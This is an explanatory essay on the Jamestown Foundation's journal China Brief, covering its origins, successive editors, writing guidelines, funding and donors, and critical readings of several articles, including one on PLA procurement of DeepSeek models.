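# China Brief, the Jamestown Foundation's journal on China: its editors, sources and publishing model

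## What China Brief is, where it came from and who has edited it

China Brief is an online journal about Chinese politics, security, economics and technology. The Jamestown Foundation, a private research institute in Washington, D.C., has published it since July 2001, usually every two weeks, and it is free to read on the foundation's website. Articles run to about 2,000 words. According to the foundation's *About China Brief*, the journal is intended for policymakers, intelligence and military personnel, academics, journalists and business leaders, and newspapers in East Asia regularly translate and reprint its articles. Contributors receive a fixed fee for each published article.

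China Brief's authors practise open-source analysis, the study of a government or army from material anyone may lawfully read, such as newspapers, speeches, laws and tenders. Jamestown wants them to work from primary sources, meaning the original document or statement rather than a report about it. Its older guides also use the term "indigenous sources" for sources from the country under study. For China, many of these are party sources, which are texts issued by the Chinese Communist Party or by an outlet it controls, such as the newspaper *People's Daily*. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also answers to the party and produces its own documents. These include procurement notices, in which a public body announces what it wants to buy or has bought, and texts on doctrine, including the idea of intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which artificial intelligence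 shapes command, weapons and decisions.

The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Writing Guidelines* (2016) set the aim of providing information that "should be, but is not always, available through official or intelligence ...". Filling gaps in what governments know is an odd ambition for a small private publisher's journal, but it makes more sense given what Jamestown did before it took up China.

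### From Soviet defectors to China

William Geimer founded the Jamestown Foundation to help Soviet-bloc defectors share what they knew through articles, books, speeches and briefings. The foundation gives the most prominence to two of them. Arkady Shevchenko was an undersecretary general of the United Nations when he defected, and his memoir *Breaking With Moscow* described Soviet diplomacy from the inside. Ion Pacepa, who had been Romania's acting intelligence chief, wrote *Red Horizons* with the foundation's help, and the book reached Romanians through broadcasts and smuggled copies.

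In praising its own work, Jamestown says that many of the key accusations at the trial of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu came word for word from Pacepa's book, and that the foundation made "a direct contribution to the downfall of Communism". Jamestown is a little more cautious on its older *About Us* page, also self-praise, where it says that "some" people credit Pacepa's revelations with the fall of the regime.

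Jamestown gives two different years for the start of its work. Its history page gives 1983, as did the masthead of China Brief in 2001. *About Us* and the 2023 press release announcing a new president give 1984. None of them explains the difference.

The first issue of China Brief, dated July 12, 2001, opened with an article by Arthur Waldron of the University of Pennsylvania comparing China with the Soviet Union. In *CHINA 2001 VS USSR 1981*, Waldron (2001) asked whether China might produce a surprise like the one that had overtaken European communism a dozen years earlier, and thought the possibility "rather large". The title refers to 1981, though the events he described took place in 1989. The article's most recent evidence was a Communist Party document about social unrest, which Waldron said Western media had already reported widely.

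The journal returned to the question in October with a debate on Gordon Chang's book *The Coming Collapse of China*, which predicted that Communist rule could fall within five or ten years. June Dreyer considered what would follow if Chang was right, Bob Sutter argued that such predictions were premature, and Chang (2001) answered them in *CHANG'S REPLY*. Sutter's argument held up better, since the party was still in power when the ten years ended in 2011.

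### The issue of November 21, 2001

The tenth issue, by Mei, Yao and colleagues (2001), is a fair sample of the early journal. Its masthead reads "weekly journal of opinion and analysis". "Opinion" was accurate enough, but the journal actually appeared about once a fortnight, with ten issues in the nineteen weeks since July and the next announced on the same page for December 6.

Four articles fill eleven pages. The editors identified Yao Jin as the pen name of a Chinese writer and Wen Yu as that of a former Chinese official. They introduced Mei Duzhe only as a Chinese scientist teaching at "a leading Western university" and didn't say whether the name was real. Only Willy Wo-Lap Lam, then a senior China analyst for CNN in Hong Kong, clearly used his own name. This looks a lot like the defector method applied to a new country, with insiders giving their accounts and the publisher vouching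 for them. Critics of the party had good reason to hide their names, but a reader who knows neither the author nor the author's sources has no way to check the account.

Mei argued that Beijing tried to influence Chinese-language media in the United States in four ways. It bought newspapers and stations, or large stakes in them; pressed independent outlets through their business ties with China; paid for air time and advertising space and supplied free programmes; and placed its own people in newsrooms. The four main newspapers had a claimed combined circulation of over 700,000, and Mei wrote that the Chinese government directly or indirectly controlled three of them.

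Mei cited no source for nearly all of this. The population figures come from the 2000 census and the figures on language from a media guide's website. The most damaging claim, that staff at the New York office of the newspaper *Ming Pao* regarded the Chinese consulate as their "true boss", rests on what unnamed employees had told unnamed "sources". Mei also wrote that another paper's San Francisco office put advertisements for the spiritual movement Falun Gong on its least-viewed page 90 percent of the time, without saying who had counted. Mei conceded that no formal analysis of the effect on readers existed, but offered "startlingly apathetic responses" to the September 11 attacks as a sign of it. Mei may have been right about a good part of this, but readers cannot tell from the article which part.

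Yao Jin's profile of Hu Jintao, then China's vice president and heir apparent, is more useful because it ends with a forecast. It is also full of insider detail. When Jiang Zemin, the outgoing leader, told Hu to deal with a liberal scholar, Hu ordered critical articles but allowed only five, all in one newspaper. Liberal intellectuals in Beijing nicknamed Hu "grandson", slang for a yes-man. Yao expected Jiang to overshadow Hu for at least the first five years of Hu's rule, from 2002 to 2007. In the next five, Yao predicted, Jiang and the other elders would be too old to interfere, and Hu would show himself "a force for faster political and economic changes". Yao called this the best guess and added that no one was sure.

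Yao was right about Jiang for a while. The Jamestown Foundation's *Latest China Brief Articles* lists an article from March 2003, when Hu took over the presidency, with "Jiang on top" in its headline. But Jiang gave up his last post, the chair of the Central Military Commission, in September 2004, three years before Yao expected Hu to have a free hand. A crackdown on the press followed, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' survey *China (including Hong Kong)*.

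Political reform did not speed up in the second term either. In December 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison after he helped to write Charter 08, a manifesto for multiparty democracy. The economic half of the forecast is harder to judge because Yao named no measure for it. Yao seems to have mistaken caution for hidden liberalism. Everything in the article also fits a man who simply avoided trouble, and its title, about a bird that keeps its head down, supports that reading.

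Wen Yu's forecast for Zeng Qinghong, Jiang's right-hand man, was more accurate. Wen thought it most likely that Zeng would rule alongside Hu and a new premier, with Jiang behind the scenes. Zeng did become vice president and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost circle, as Lam noted in the December 7, 2015 issue (Wood, Lam and colleagues, 2015).

Lam's two articles show how much the journal's sourcing changed between 2001 and 2015. In 2001, writing about Beijing's plans for Taiwan's elections, he relied on "a source close to Beijing's Taiwan policy establishment", "diplomatic analysts" and an unnamed member of the Politburo, and gave no references. In 2015, writing about the anti-corruption campaign of China's leader Xi Jinping, he cited an outlet and a date for most of his facts, with links, many of them to *People's Daily* and the state news agency Xinhua.

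He was still guessing when he explained why people thought Zeng Qinghong might be the next to fall. He pointed to an article on the website of the party's discipline commission about a corrupt Prince Qing of the Qing dynasty, whose name shares a character with Zeng's. But readers can open the article and judge the guess for themselves. By then the masthead had also changed, to "bi-weekly journal of information and analysis".

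### The editors

The order of editors below comes from mastheads, Jamestown's author pages and biographies published by other institutions. "About" means the date is inferred from the subjects of an editor's articles or from the preceding or following editors, and a dash means unknown.

| Editor | In post | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard D. Fisher Jr. | 2001 to about mid-2003 | Heritage Foundation; House Republican Policy Committee | International Assessment and Strategy Center |
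| – | about mid-2003 to late 2005 | – | – |
| Rian Jensen (associate editor) | about late 2005 to early 2006 | – | – |
| Joseph E. Lin (associate editor) | about 2006 to September 2007 | – | – |
| Russell Hsiao | October 2007 to July 2011 | Taiwan Foundation for Democracy | Project 2049 Institute; Global Taiwan Institute |
| Peter Mattis | 2011 to 2013 | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | congressional staff; president of Jamestown |
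| David Cohen | 2013 to 2014 | freelance journalist in Beijing and the US | – |
| Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga | about late 2014 to mid-2015 | internships at research institutes and a congressional commission | RAND Corporation |
| Peter Wood | 2015 to 2018 | American Enterprise Institute | – |
| Matt Schrader | from about February 2018 | finance and public relations in Beijing; Global Taiwan Institute | Alliance for Securing Democracy |
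| John Dotson | by March 2019 to about autumn 2020 | US Navy; staff of a congressional commission | Global Taiwan Institute |
| Elizabeth Chen | about November 2020 to summer 2021 | EastWest Institute; Greenpoint Group | – |
| John S. Van Oudenaren | between summer 2021 and July 2024 | National Bureau of Asian Research | BluePath Labs |
| Arran Hope | by July 2024, still listed in June 2026 | reporter for The China Project | – |

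Least is known about the journal's editors before 2007. The Jamestown Foundation's *Richard D. Fisher, Jr* lists Fisher as managing editor, with articles from the journal's first summer to about the time of the SARS epidemic in 2003. He wrote mainly about weapons. One of his last pieces opened by admitting that the vast weight of reporting pointed to a mutated coronavirus, then urged readers not to rule out a link between SARS and Chinese biological warfare. It is not known who succeeded him as managing editor.

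Around the turn of 2006, Rian Jensen signed the notes to special issues on energy, Africa and social unrest, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Rian Jensen* collects. Joseph E. Lin followed him. Both were associate editors, so someone may have ranked above them, possibly Waldron. ChinaFile's *China Brief*, a listing from Wood's time, still describes the journal as appearing under Waldron's direction.

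Lin wrote a column of short news items called "In a Fortnight". The Jamestown Foundation's *Joseph E. Lin* shows a different practice from that of 2001. One item reports an editorial in *Jiefangjun Bao*, the PLA's official newspaper, and names its two writers. The column continued for more than ten years after Lin.

The editors' dates are firmer from October 2007. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress chartered, gives Hsiao's dates to the month in *Russell Hsiao*. Mattis came next, then Cohen. The Jamestown Foundation's *David Cohen* dates Cohen's editorship to 2013–2014. In the summer of 2013, Andrew Chubb asked across two issues of China Brief how much sense an analyst can make of Chinese official sources. As editor, Cohen took up this question about the journal's method in an essay of his own.

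USCC's *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga* (2024) confirms that he was editor but gives no dates, so his term has to be inferred from those of the editors before and after him. Cohen's regular columns stop in September 2014. The Jamestown Foundation's *Peter Wood* lists among Wood's articles the introduction to a mid-2015 special issue on China's defence white paper. That introduction begins "As Editors, we", which suggests that Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Wood shared the work during a handover.

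Lin and Cohen gave Chinese terms in the Latin alphabet, as in *hexie shehui* for "harmonious society". Wood printed the Chinese characters instead, and Dotson and Chen later gave both. Many characters share a sound, so a romanized term can be hard to trace. With the characters, readers can paste the term into a search engine and look for the original document.

Matt Schrader's columns begin in February 2018. He edited China Brief while working as an analyst at the Crumpton Group, a business intelligence firm, and studying for a master's degree, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Matt Schrader*. That is light staffing for a publication that Jamestown calls its flagship on China. John Dotson was editor by March 18, 2019, according to *China Brief Editor John Dotson Cited by Palm Beach Post* (2019), and Jamestown was still running his columns in September 2020.

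Chen's regular columns began about two months later. The Jamestown Foundation's *Elizabeth Chen* credits Chen with special issues on Chinese information operations and on the party's centenary, and Chen still wrote the lead article in the July 30, 2021, issue (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2021). By then Dotson was back as an author. Dotson (2021) described how Xinhua and other state media get their material into English-language online outlets, a subject close to Mei Duzhe's twenty years earlier.

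Van Oudenaren appears to have been editor between Chen and Hope. Neither ISDP's *John S. Van Oudenaren* nor the Global Taiwan Institute's page of the same title dates his term, so both handovers can only be placed in the three years before July 2024. Hope was editor by that month, with Sunny Cheung assisting. The Jamestown Foundation's *Our Team* listed Hope as editor in June 2026 and mentions that Hope has also edited a reference book on how the PLA is organised.

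### Careers, and Mattis's return

Few editors stayed long. Hsiao's term of nearly four years is the longest for which exact dates are available, and several others lasted two years or less. Lam has been a steadier presence than any of the editors, having written for the journal in its first summer and still being on its list of writers in 2024.

China Brief's editors have often also worked in government or at the Washington institutes that follow China and Taiwan. Fisher advised the USCC on the PLA (Global Taiwan Institute, *Richard Fisher*). Beauchamp-Mustafaga had been an intern at the USCC (38 North, *Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga*), and Dotson had been on its staff after serving as a naval officer. Hsiao came from the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy and now heads the Global Taiwan Institute. Dotson is the institute's director (Global Taiwan Institute, *John Dotson*), and Schrader worked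 there before he joined Jamestown (Alliance for Securing Democracy, *Matt Schrader*).

Given these careers, the editors and much of their audience probably have a similar sense of which questions about China are worth asking, especially those about Taiwan, the PLA and the party's influence abroad. The careers are not evidence against any single article.

Mattis has gone furthest along this route. He began his government career as a counterintelligence analyst at the CIA, and after editing China Brief he stayed on as a Jamestown fellow until 2018. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Staff*, he was staff director of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China from 2019 to 2021, where he was on the team that worked on laws about Hong Kong, Tibet and the Uyghurs, including the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. He then worked for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which lent him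 to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

In the fall of 2023 Mattis returned to Jamestown as president, succeeding Glen Howard, who had held the post for twenty years. Jamestown's chairman, Willem de Vogel, said of Mattis's time as editor that he had "trained for two years under Mr. Howard". Waldron, a university professor, had once directed China Brief, but by July 2024 the Jamestown Foundation's *About China Brief* listed it as under Mattis's direction, so a former editor now oversees the current one. Mattis was still president in 2026, when the Jamestown Foundation's home page listed interviews he had given in that role. The page names no editor for China Brief, so Hope's listing in June 2026 is the latest firm evidence of who holds the job.

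## How an issue is written and paid for: December 6, 2025

China Brief's issue of December 6, 2025 contains seven pieces by nine authors. It is Volume 25, Issue 22, although its file name uses 21. Jamestown publishes the pieces individually on its website before collecting them into an issue, and the two oldest had been online since November 25. The newest piece links to copies of web pages saved on December 8, so someone was still working on it two days after the cover date.

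| Subject | Type | Author | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's secretive Shijian satellites | Article | Arran Hope | editor of China Brief |
| Chinese consular events in Canada | Article | Sze-Fung Lee | independent researcher |
| China, Russia and North Korea | Article | Seong-Hyon Lee | George H. W. Bush Foundation for US-China Relations; Harvard University Asia Center |
| Export of internet censorship tools | Article | Athena Tong and Yun-Ting Cai | University of Tokyo; DSET, a Taiwanese research institute |
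| Beijing Dance Academy | Article | Frank Tian Xie | business professor, University of South Carolina Aiken |
| Purge in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command | Note | Zi Yang | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore |
| Chinese coast guard near Taiwan | Note | Ying Yu Lin and Tzu-Hao Liao | professor and doctoral student, Tamkang University, Taiwan |

Of the nine contributors, only Hope is on Jamestown's staff. Five of the others work at universities or institutes in Asia, three of them in Taiwan. Two hold posts at American institutions and one is independent. None of the biographies mentions government service, though former officials wrote for the early issues and several editors have served in government.

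The authors in Taiwan bring local knowledge and a local point of view. Lin and Liao describe Chinese coast guard ships entering the waters around Kinmen, a Taiwan-held island near the Chinese coast. Their account of the ships' movements comes from Taiwan's coast guard.

### The rules and how far the authors keep them

An author first emails a pitch of roughly 150 words that outlines the piece and lists its main sources, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Submission Guide*. If the editors approve it, the author writes a draft, responds to their edits and may send a second draft, which is usually the last, though the editor can ask for a third. A typical issue has five full-length articles and two or three Notes of about 1,000 words, and the December issue fits that pattern. The guide is undated, so some of its rules may be newer than the issue.

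Authors must open with an event from the two weeks before they submit, backed by a Chinese-language source. Submission dates aren't public, but judging by the publication date, only Hope's article and Lin and Liao's clearly did this. Xie opened with a move by American lawmakers that the Associated Press had reported in July, five months earlier. Tong and Cai opened with a November report by the AI company Anthropic about hackers linked to the Chinese state, although their subject is a document leak from September. The rule seems to encourage authors to attach news to articles that don't need it.

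Authors should also save a copy of every web page they cite, because pages in China often move or disappear. Xie's article, for example, compares the Chinese and English websites of the Beijing Dance Academy. In November 2024, the English site left out four of the academy's eleven leaders, including those responsible for propaganda and for the party's influence work. The academy has since changed its leadership, so saved copies are the best way to check such a comparison.

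Authors must also print the original Chinese after every quotation, so a reader of Chinese can catch translation mistakes immediately. For example, in an article about the export of state control over the internet, Tong and Cai write that Beijing's plans call for "digital sovereignty," but the characters they add, 数字中国, mean "Digital China."

The rules don't ensure that an author chooses the right source for a claim. Lin and Liao argue that Beijing spoke of a "blockade" of Taiwan in 2022 and 2023 but since 2024 has increasingly used "quarantine", a word for selective checks on ships. Such a shift would be valuable evidence of a change in Chinese planning, but they quote no Chinese official using the new word. Their sources are an earlier China Brief article and a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.

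Sze-Fung Lee's numbers are also hard to check, in this case because they come from Lee's own research and the article doesn't link to a list of events. Lee counted at least 105 events since 2015 at which Chinese diplomats offered consular services outside their consulates, in "11 provinces" of Canada. Canada has ten provinces, and Lee also counts Yukon, a territory. Lee credits the embassy with 35 events and each of four consulates with at least 19, which adds up to at least 111. The totals may differ because some events had two hosts.

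A weakness of Xie's article is that some of its sources have a stake in the subject. The first count of party members among the academy's leaders came from the Falun Dafa Information Center, which speaks for Falun Gong. Xie rightly disclosed this in an endnote and checked the count against the original documents. But the article also claims that a New York theatre cancelled a contract with Shen Yun, a dance company with ties to Falun Gong, partly because of an exchange agreement between the theatre's university and the academy. The only source for this claim is an interview with a representative of Shen Yun's hosting organisation, and the article includes no reply from the university.

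Jamestown bans policy recommendations, and none of the seven pieces tells a government what to do. Seong-Hyon Lee comes closest with "The world must learn to read that silence as a statement of intent." Lee is referring to the absence of the word "denuclearization" from Chinese accounts of four meetings with North and South Korean leaders and ministers between September and November 2025. Readers can confirm the omission by checking the accounts, but Lee makes a much bigger claim, that Beijing now accepts a nuclear North Korea. The article cites no earlier account that contained the word, and Chinese diplomats might also drop it to avoid annoying a guest.

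Jamestown calls large language models "invaluable research assistants" but rejects any article that a model has written, even in part. Outsiders can't check whether authors follow this rule. Under the guide, authors must verify what they learn from such tools and should tell the editors when in doubt, but they don't have to tell readers.

### How the guides changed

The Jamestown Foundation's 2016 guide and its 2022 successor are nearly identical apart from the fee. The current guide is largely new.

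| | 2016 | 2022 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a full article | $350 | $400 | on request |
| Fee for a short piece | $100 | not stated | on request |
| Western media as sources | strongly discouraged | strongly discouraged | acceptable for unique reporting |
| Original Chinese | preferred for terms | preferred for terms | required after quotations |
| Saving web pages | no rule | no rule | where possible |
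| AI-generated text | no rule | no rule | banned |

American consumer prices rose by about 22 percent between 2016 and 2022, so the $50 increase in the fee left authors slightly worse off. Either fee is small for a 2,000-word article based on research in Chinese. The pay probably suits people who already have a salary and want readers in Washington, as most of the December authors do.

The change on Western media is sensible. Under the old rule, an author who learned something from a Reuters investigation had a reason to cite a Chinese outlet that repeated it. Under the current guide, authors should credit whoever found the information, though this also makes it easier to write about China with few Chinese sources. A less sensible change was dropping the older guides' promise that Jamestown checked each submission for accuracy.

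### Zi Yang's twelve sources

The PLA's Eastern Theater Command would fight a war over Taiwan or in the East China Sea. Yang (2025), in *Leadership Turmoil Impacts Eastern Theater Command Readiness*, argued that a purge had left the command "effectively leaderless" and that China was therefore unlikely to escalate its quarrel with Japan. The quarrel began on November 7, when Japan's prime minister said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence.

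A commander and a political commissar run the theater command together. The commissar represents the party and chairs the command's party committee, which makes the main decisions. On October 17 the party announced that it had expelled nine generals and admirals, including the commander, Lin Xiangyang. The commissar, Liu Qingsong, then missed a mandatory meeting of the party's Central Committee and had not appeared in public since early October.

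Yang gives twelve citations in the text:

| Type of source | Citations | Outlets |
|---|---|---|
| PLA | 0 | – |
| Party | 1 | Xinhua |
| Other Chinese | 2 | Sina; *South China Morning Post* (Hong Kong) |
| Taiwanese | 2 | UDN; CNA |
| Other Asian | 2 | *Nikkei* (Japan); *Lianhe Zaobao* (Singapore) |
| Western | 5 | BBC; *The Diplomat*; a US Air Force cyber unit; China Brief (twice) |

CNA is assumed here to be Taiwan's Central News Agency, though a Singaporean broadcaster uses the same initials. Five or six of the twelve sources are in Chinese, including the BBC report. Only one source is from the party and none is from the PLA, which is very little for an article about the Chinese military in a journal that insists on Chinese sources. Yang cites the American air force unit on how the party committee would work in wartime.

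The Xinhua report is good evidence that the party expelled Lin and accused him of corruption and "serious violations of Party discipline". It can't show whether these were the real reasons, because the party uses the same wording for many fallen officials and controls both the investigation and the announcement. Liu's absence is weaker evidence. An investigation is the most likely explanation, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from illness or a secret assignment. Yang carefully writes that Liu "is yet to be purged".

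Yang also acknowledges not knowing who the acting commander was, and names four deputies as candidates. The evidence fits a command without its two permanent heads, but "effectively leaderless" is too strong if one of those deputies was in charge.

Yang's conclusion is the most important part of the argument but also the weakest, because it cites no sources for its claims that the purge "inevitably erodes readiness", damages morale and makes escalation less likely. News of dismissals can't establish these effects. An analyst would need evidence of how the command trains and operates, such as the pace and complexity of its exercises before and after October.

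Other analysts have read the same purge differently. Yang cites *The Diplomat* and an earlier China Brief article, *Political Purification and Strategic Realignment in the PLA*, for the view that factional conflict lay behind Lin's fall. The China Brief article describes a group of senior officers who controlled promotions and favoured their own network. It agrees that a long blockade or a landing on Taiwan had become less likely to succeed, but concludes that the remaining leaders might turn to missile strikes or attempts to kill Taiwan's leaders instead.

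China Leadership Monitor published an analysis of the careers of more than three dozen senior officers dismissed since July 2023. The analysis found factional explanations less convincing and concluded that Xi's main aim was to improve readiness. An article in Small Wars Journal quotes the Pentagon's view that the purges may hurt the PLA in the short term but could improve it in the long term. These explanations of Xi's motives can't all be right, and public biographies probably don't have enough detail to decide between them.

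The Washington Examiner's *China military purge increases medium-term Taiwan threat* reports that General Yang Zhibin, an air force officer, soon filled the vacancy at the head of the command. He wasn't one of the four deputies, but Zi Yang had listed them only as possible stand-ins. The same article cites an editorial in the PLA's official newspaper that accuses Zhang Youxia, another fallen general, of gravely harming combat readiness. So there are PLA sources on the purges, though an editorial against a disgraced general isn't neutral evidence.

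By February 2026 Zi Yang had widened his analysis from one command to the whole leadership. In *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, Yang (2026) argued that Xi had replaced senior officers' collective judgement with his own and would probably put loyalty before competence in new appointments. This is a better argument than the one about an empty post, because it would still hold after Xi had filled the vacancies. The Jamestown Foundation's *After the Purge* is more specific, citing the removal of the head of the Joint Staff Department, which allocates resources among the theater commands, when the PLA's joint training was still at an early stage.

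### Who pays

Because China Brief is free, subscribing only means joining a mailing list. The Jamestown Foundation reported 7,000 email subscribers to the journal in its tax filing for 2023, the latest available, which Siviq's *Jamestown Foundation* reproduces. Jamestown also has a Substack newsletter with over 4,000 subscribers, which covers Russia, Eastern Europe and Central Asia as well as China.

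Jamestown takes in almost nothing from sales to readers. The filing records no income from programme services, where subscription fees would normally appear. Jamestown sold goods for $11,402 that had cost it $11,489.

The journal cost $243,581 in 2023, or about $35 for each email subscriber. This was roughly a quarter of what Jamestown spent on its programmes and about half the cost of its *Eurasia Daily Monitor*, which covers Russia and its neighbours. Authors' fees were probably a small part of the journal's cost. At the 2022 rate, fees for five full articles in each of 24 issues would total $48,000.

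Gifts pay for nearly everything the foundation does. ProPublica's *Jamestown Foundation*, which collects its filings, shows that from 2011 to 2023 yearly income ranged from about $620,000 to $1.76 million and spending from $1.09 million to $1.61 million. In 2023 income was at its lowest and spending at its highest, which left a deficit of $990,241.

That looks worse than it was, because American charities generally record a firm pledge as income when the donor makes it, even if the money comes later. Unpaid pledges to Jamestown fell from $488,250 to $7,500 during 2023, so some of the money that arrived that year had probably been counted as income earlier. But spending did rise by 39 percent that year, when Mattis took over from Howard as president. Howard's pay and benefits came to $404,526, a quarter of all spending, and legal fees were nearly $98,000. At the end of the year Jamestown had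 net assets of about $2 million, enough to cover about fifteen months of spending at that rate.

The Jamestown Foundation names two donors on its funding page, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a major funder of conservative causes in the United States. Both have to publish their grants. Granted AI's *Jamestown Foundation*, which draws on such records, lists about $1.3 million from each between 2020 and 2024, together almost all of the $2.7 million in foundation grants it found. Several amounts appear more than once in the same year, so the total may include duplicates.

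The foundation grants recorded for 2020 to 2023 equal about half of the $4.6 million in gifts that Jamestown reported for those years. Most of the other donors are unknown because the public version of the filing withholds their names. Some of them must have given large sums, because the filing's test for broad public support implies that at least 61 percent of the gifts from 2019 to 2023 came from donors who each gave more than about $113,000.

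In 2001 Jamestown stated that no government funded it. Its 2023 tax filing is consistent with that, since it lists all $601,977 of contributions under other gifts and none on the separate line for government grants. ProPublica's figures show no programme income, which would normally include payments for contract research, in any year from 2011 to 2023, but they don't separate government grants from other gifts in the earlier years.

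Jamestown is only partly open about its donors, but many institutes are less open. According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), about 40 percent of leading American foreign policy institutes disclose no donors. Quincy campaigns for a less military foreign policy, so it has its own reasons to examine other institutes' funding.

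Critics say Jamestown's funding and board influence what it publishes. Right Web, a project of the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, accused the foundation of having links to the CIA and advancing a neoconservative agenda. Critics can point to directors who worked in intelligence or the military. The filings list Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, up to 2021 and Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, up to 2022. In 2023 the directors still included Michael Vickers, formerly the Pentagon's top intelligence official, and two retired air force generals, Philip Breedlove and Robert Spalding. Arthur Waldron, who had directed China Brief in its early years, was also on the board. None of the directors was paid.

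Jamestown describes itself as "independent, nonpartisan" and promises "unbiased information". It may well be nonpartisan, in the sense that it doesn't take sides between American parties. But both parties have supported a hard line on China, so being nonpartisan doesn't show that its information on China is unbiased.

The December issue covers a narrow range of subjects. All seven pieces are about a Chinese military capability, Chinese influence abroad or a partnership against the West. Even the article on a dance school is about party influence on the school's foreign partners. No piece falls under "Economics & Energy", one of the guide's six topics.

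The grant records give little reason to think that donors ordered this selection. Most of the grants are for general operating support, and the few with a specific purpose mention terrorism or Russia's threat to the Black Sea, not China. Donors may prefer an institute that already shares their concerns. The Jamestown Foundation tells authors that its mission is to help the United States and its partners "understand our adversaries", and that it gives priority to articles relevant to American policy. An editor who followed those instructions could have produced much the same issue without hearing from a donor.

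## Reading the Chinese military's purchases: the DeepSeek article of October 2025

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) relies mainly on PLA sources, whereas Zi Yang wrote about the PLA without citing any. It uses the website where the PLA advertises for bids and announces the winners, along with papers by researchers at military academies. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that makes large language models, AI systems that answer questions and write text or code. Anyone can download its main models and run them on their own computers, so an army can use them without asking the company.

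Sunny Cheung, who assisted Hope on China Brief in 2024, is a fellow for China studies at Jamestown. His Jamestown author page lists earlier research for the US State Department and the defence publisher Janes, and testimony to the US Congress, the British Parliament and Taiwan's legislature. He also holds fellowships at the Taiwanese institute DSET and at the Special Competitive Studies Project, where Mattis used to work. Kai-shing Lau is an independent researcher in the Bahamas.

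### What the authors cite

Cheung and Lau write that "dozens of distinct procurement documents" from the previous six months asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They don't give an exact number, link to any of the notices or name a unit that issued one. They admit that the number is small for a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. At that rate the site would post about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. DeepSeek's share of the PLA's AI notices would be more informative, but Cheung and Lau don't give it.

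A table in the October 31 issue names five private companies that won contracts and gives the title of each project, such as "Large language model server" and "Computing power for large models". None of the titles mentions DeepSeek, and the table omits buyers, dates and prices. The full notices may well name DeepSeek in their technical requirements, but readers have no easy way to check. Oddly, Cheung and Lau cite only "PLA Procurement Portal" for their most important evidence, though they link to saved copies of several other web pages.

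Their main evidence on DeepSeek is as follows:

| Type of evidence | Amount | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| PLA procurement notices | "dozens" | what a unit wants to buy or has bought |
| Military and aerospace papers | 5 | what the researchers proposed or tried |
| Police and security-industry articles | 4 | what the writers proposed or tried |
| Statement by an aircraft designer | 1 | that a design team says it uses DeepSeek |
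| Articles in PLA newspapers | 0 | what the army wants people to hear |
| Patents | 0 | a design that someone wants to protect |

Two of the five papers come from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and one from the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, both PLA institutions. The other two appeared in aerospace journals.

### Intelligentized warfare in the papers

In Chinese military thinking, intelligentization is the third phase of the PLA's modernization, after mechanization and "informationization" (linking forces through computer networks). Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* explains that in this phase AI would let weapons operate on their own and shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it.

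In one paper, researchers at NUDT's electronic warfare college want DeepSeek to combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a live picture of the signals around a battlefield. Commanders could then change tactics or start countermeasures, such as jamming, sooner. Another paper covers drones, which need a model small enough to run on board because an enemy can jam their link to base. According to that paper, DeepSeek's models suit this job because they can discard less important information as the situation changes, which saves computing power.

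Some of the technical claims look doubtful. One paper credits DeepSeek with using about 40 percent less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, and another puts its size at about one-eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training energy, so both comparisons must rest on estimates. Cheung and Lau also cite the artillery academy's claim that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous platforms and that the "more compact V3" suits them better. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both are the same size, at 671 billion parameters. Either the academy's researchers meant smaller versions of the models or someone made a mistake. Cheung and Lau repeat the claim without comment.

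The DeepSeek article does deserve credit for reporting the PLA researchers' doubts, which an author who only wanted to alarm Washington would have left out. Some found that V3 occasionally assigned targets too aggressively. Others complained of unstable response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions.

### Planned, tested or fielded

A military system is planned when someone has designed it or asked for bids, tested when someone has run it in a simulation or trial, and fielded when units use it in their normal work. A notice asking for bids usually shows only a plan. In November 2024, for example, the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had supplied them. An award notice is better evidence because it shows the buyer chose a supplier, but the supplier may still deliver late, deliver something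 else or deliver nothing.

By this standard, Cheung and Lau's claim that the PLA wants tools based on DeepSeek holds. Their claim that pilot projects have begun in some cases is plausible, but they don't describe any military ones. Their best evidence of actual use comes from a senior designer at a state-owned aircraft company, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters and said his team was using DeepSeek. This is use in aeronautical research, not in combat.

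The two versions of the article differ in how strongly they put this. The website summary says that some powerful institutions back DeepSeek while "others remain sceptical". The PDF summary says that the PLA is "rapidly adopting" such systems in "a decisive effort", and that DeepSeek already "enhances the capabilities" of autonomous platforms. The body is almost the same in both versions, and its conclusion calls adoption "nascent". An official who read only the PDF summary would think adoption was further along than the article shows.

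Cheung and Lau also claim that "critical groups within the system" back DeepSeek, including an aircraft design institute in Chengdu and groups linked to NUDT. They cite only one paper, by four authors, on using language models to control drone swarms. Researchers often publish ideas that their employers haven't approved, so the paper can't show that either institution backs DeepSeek.

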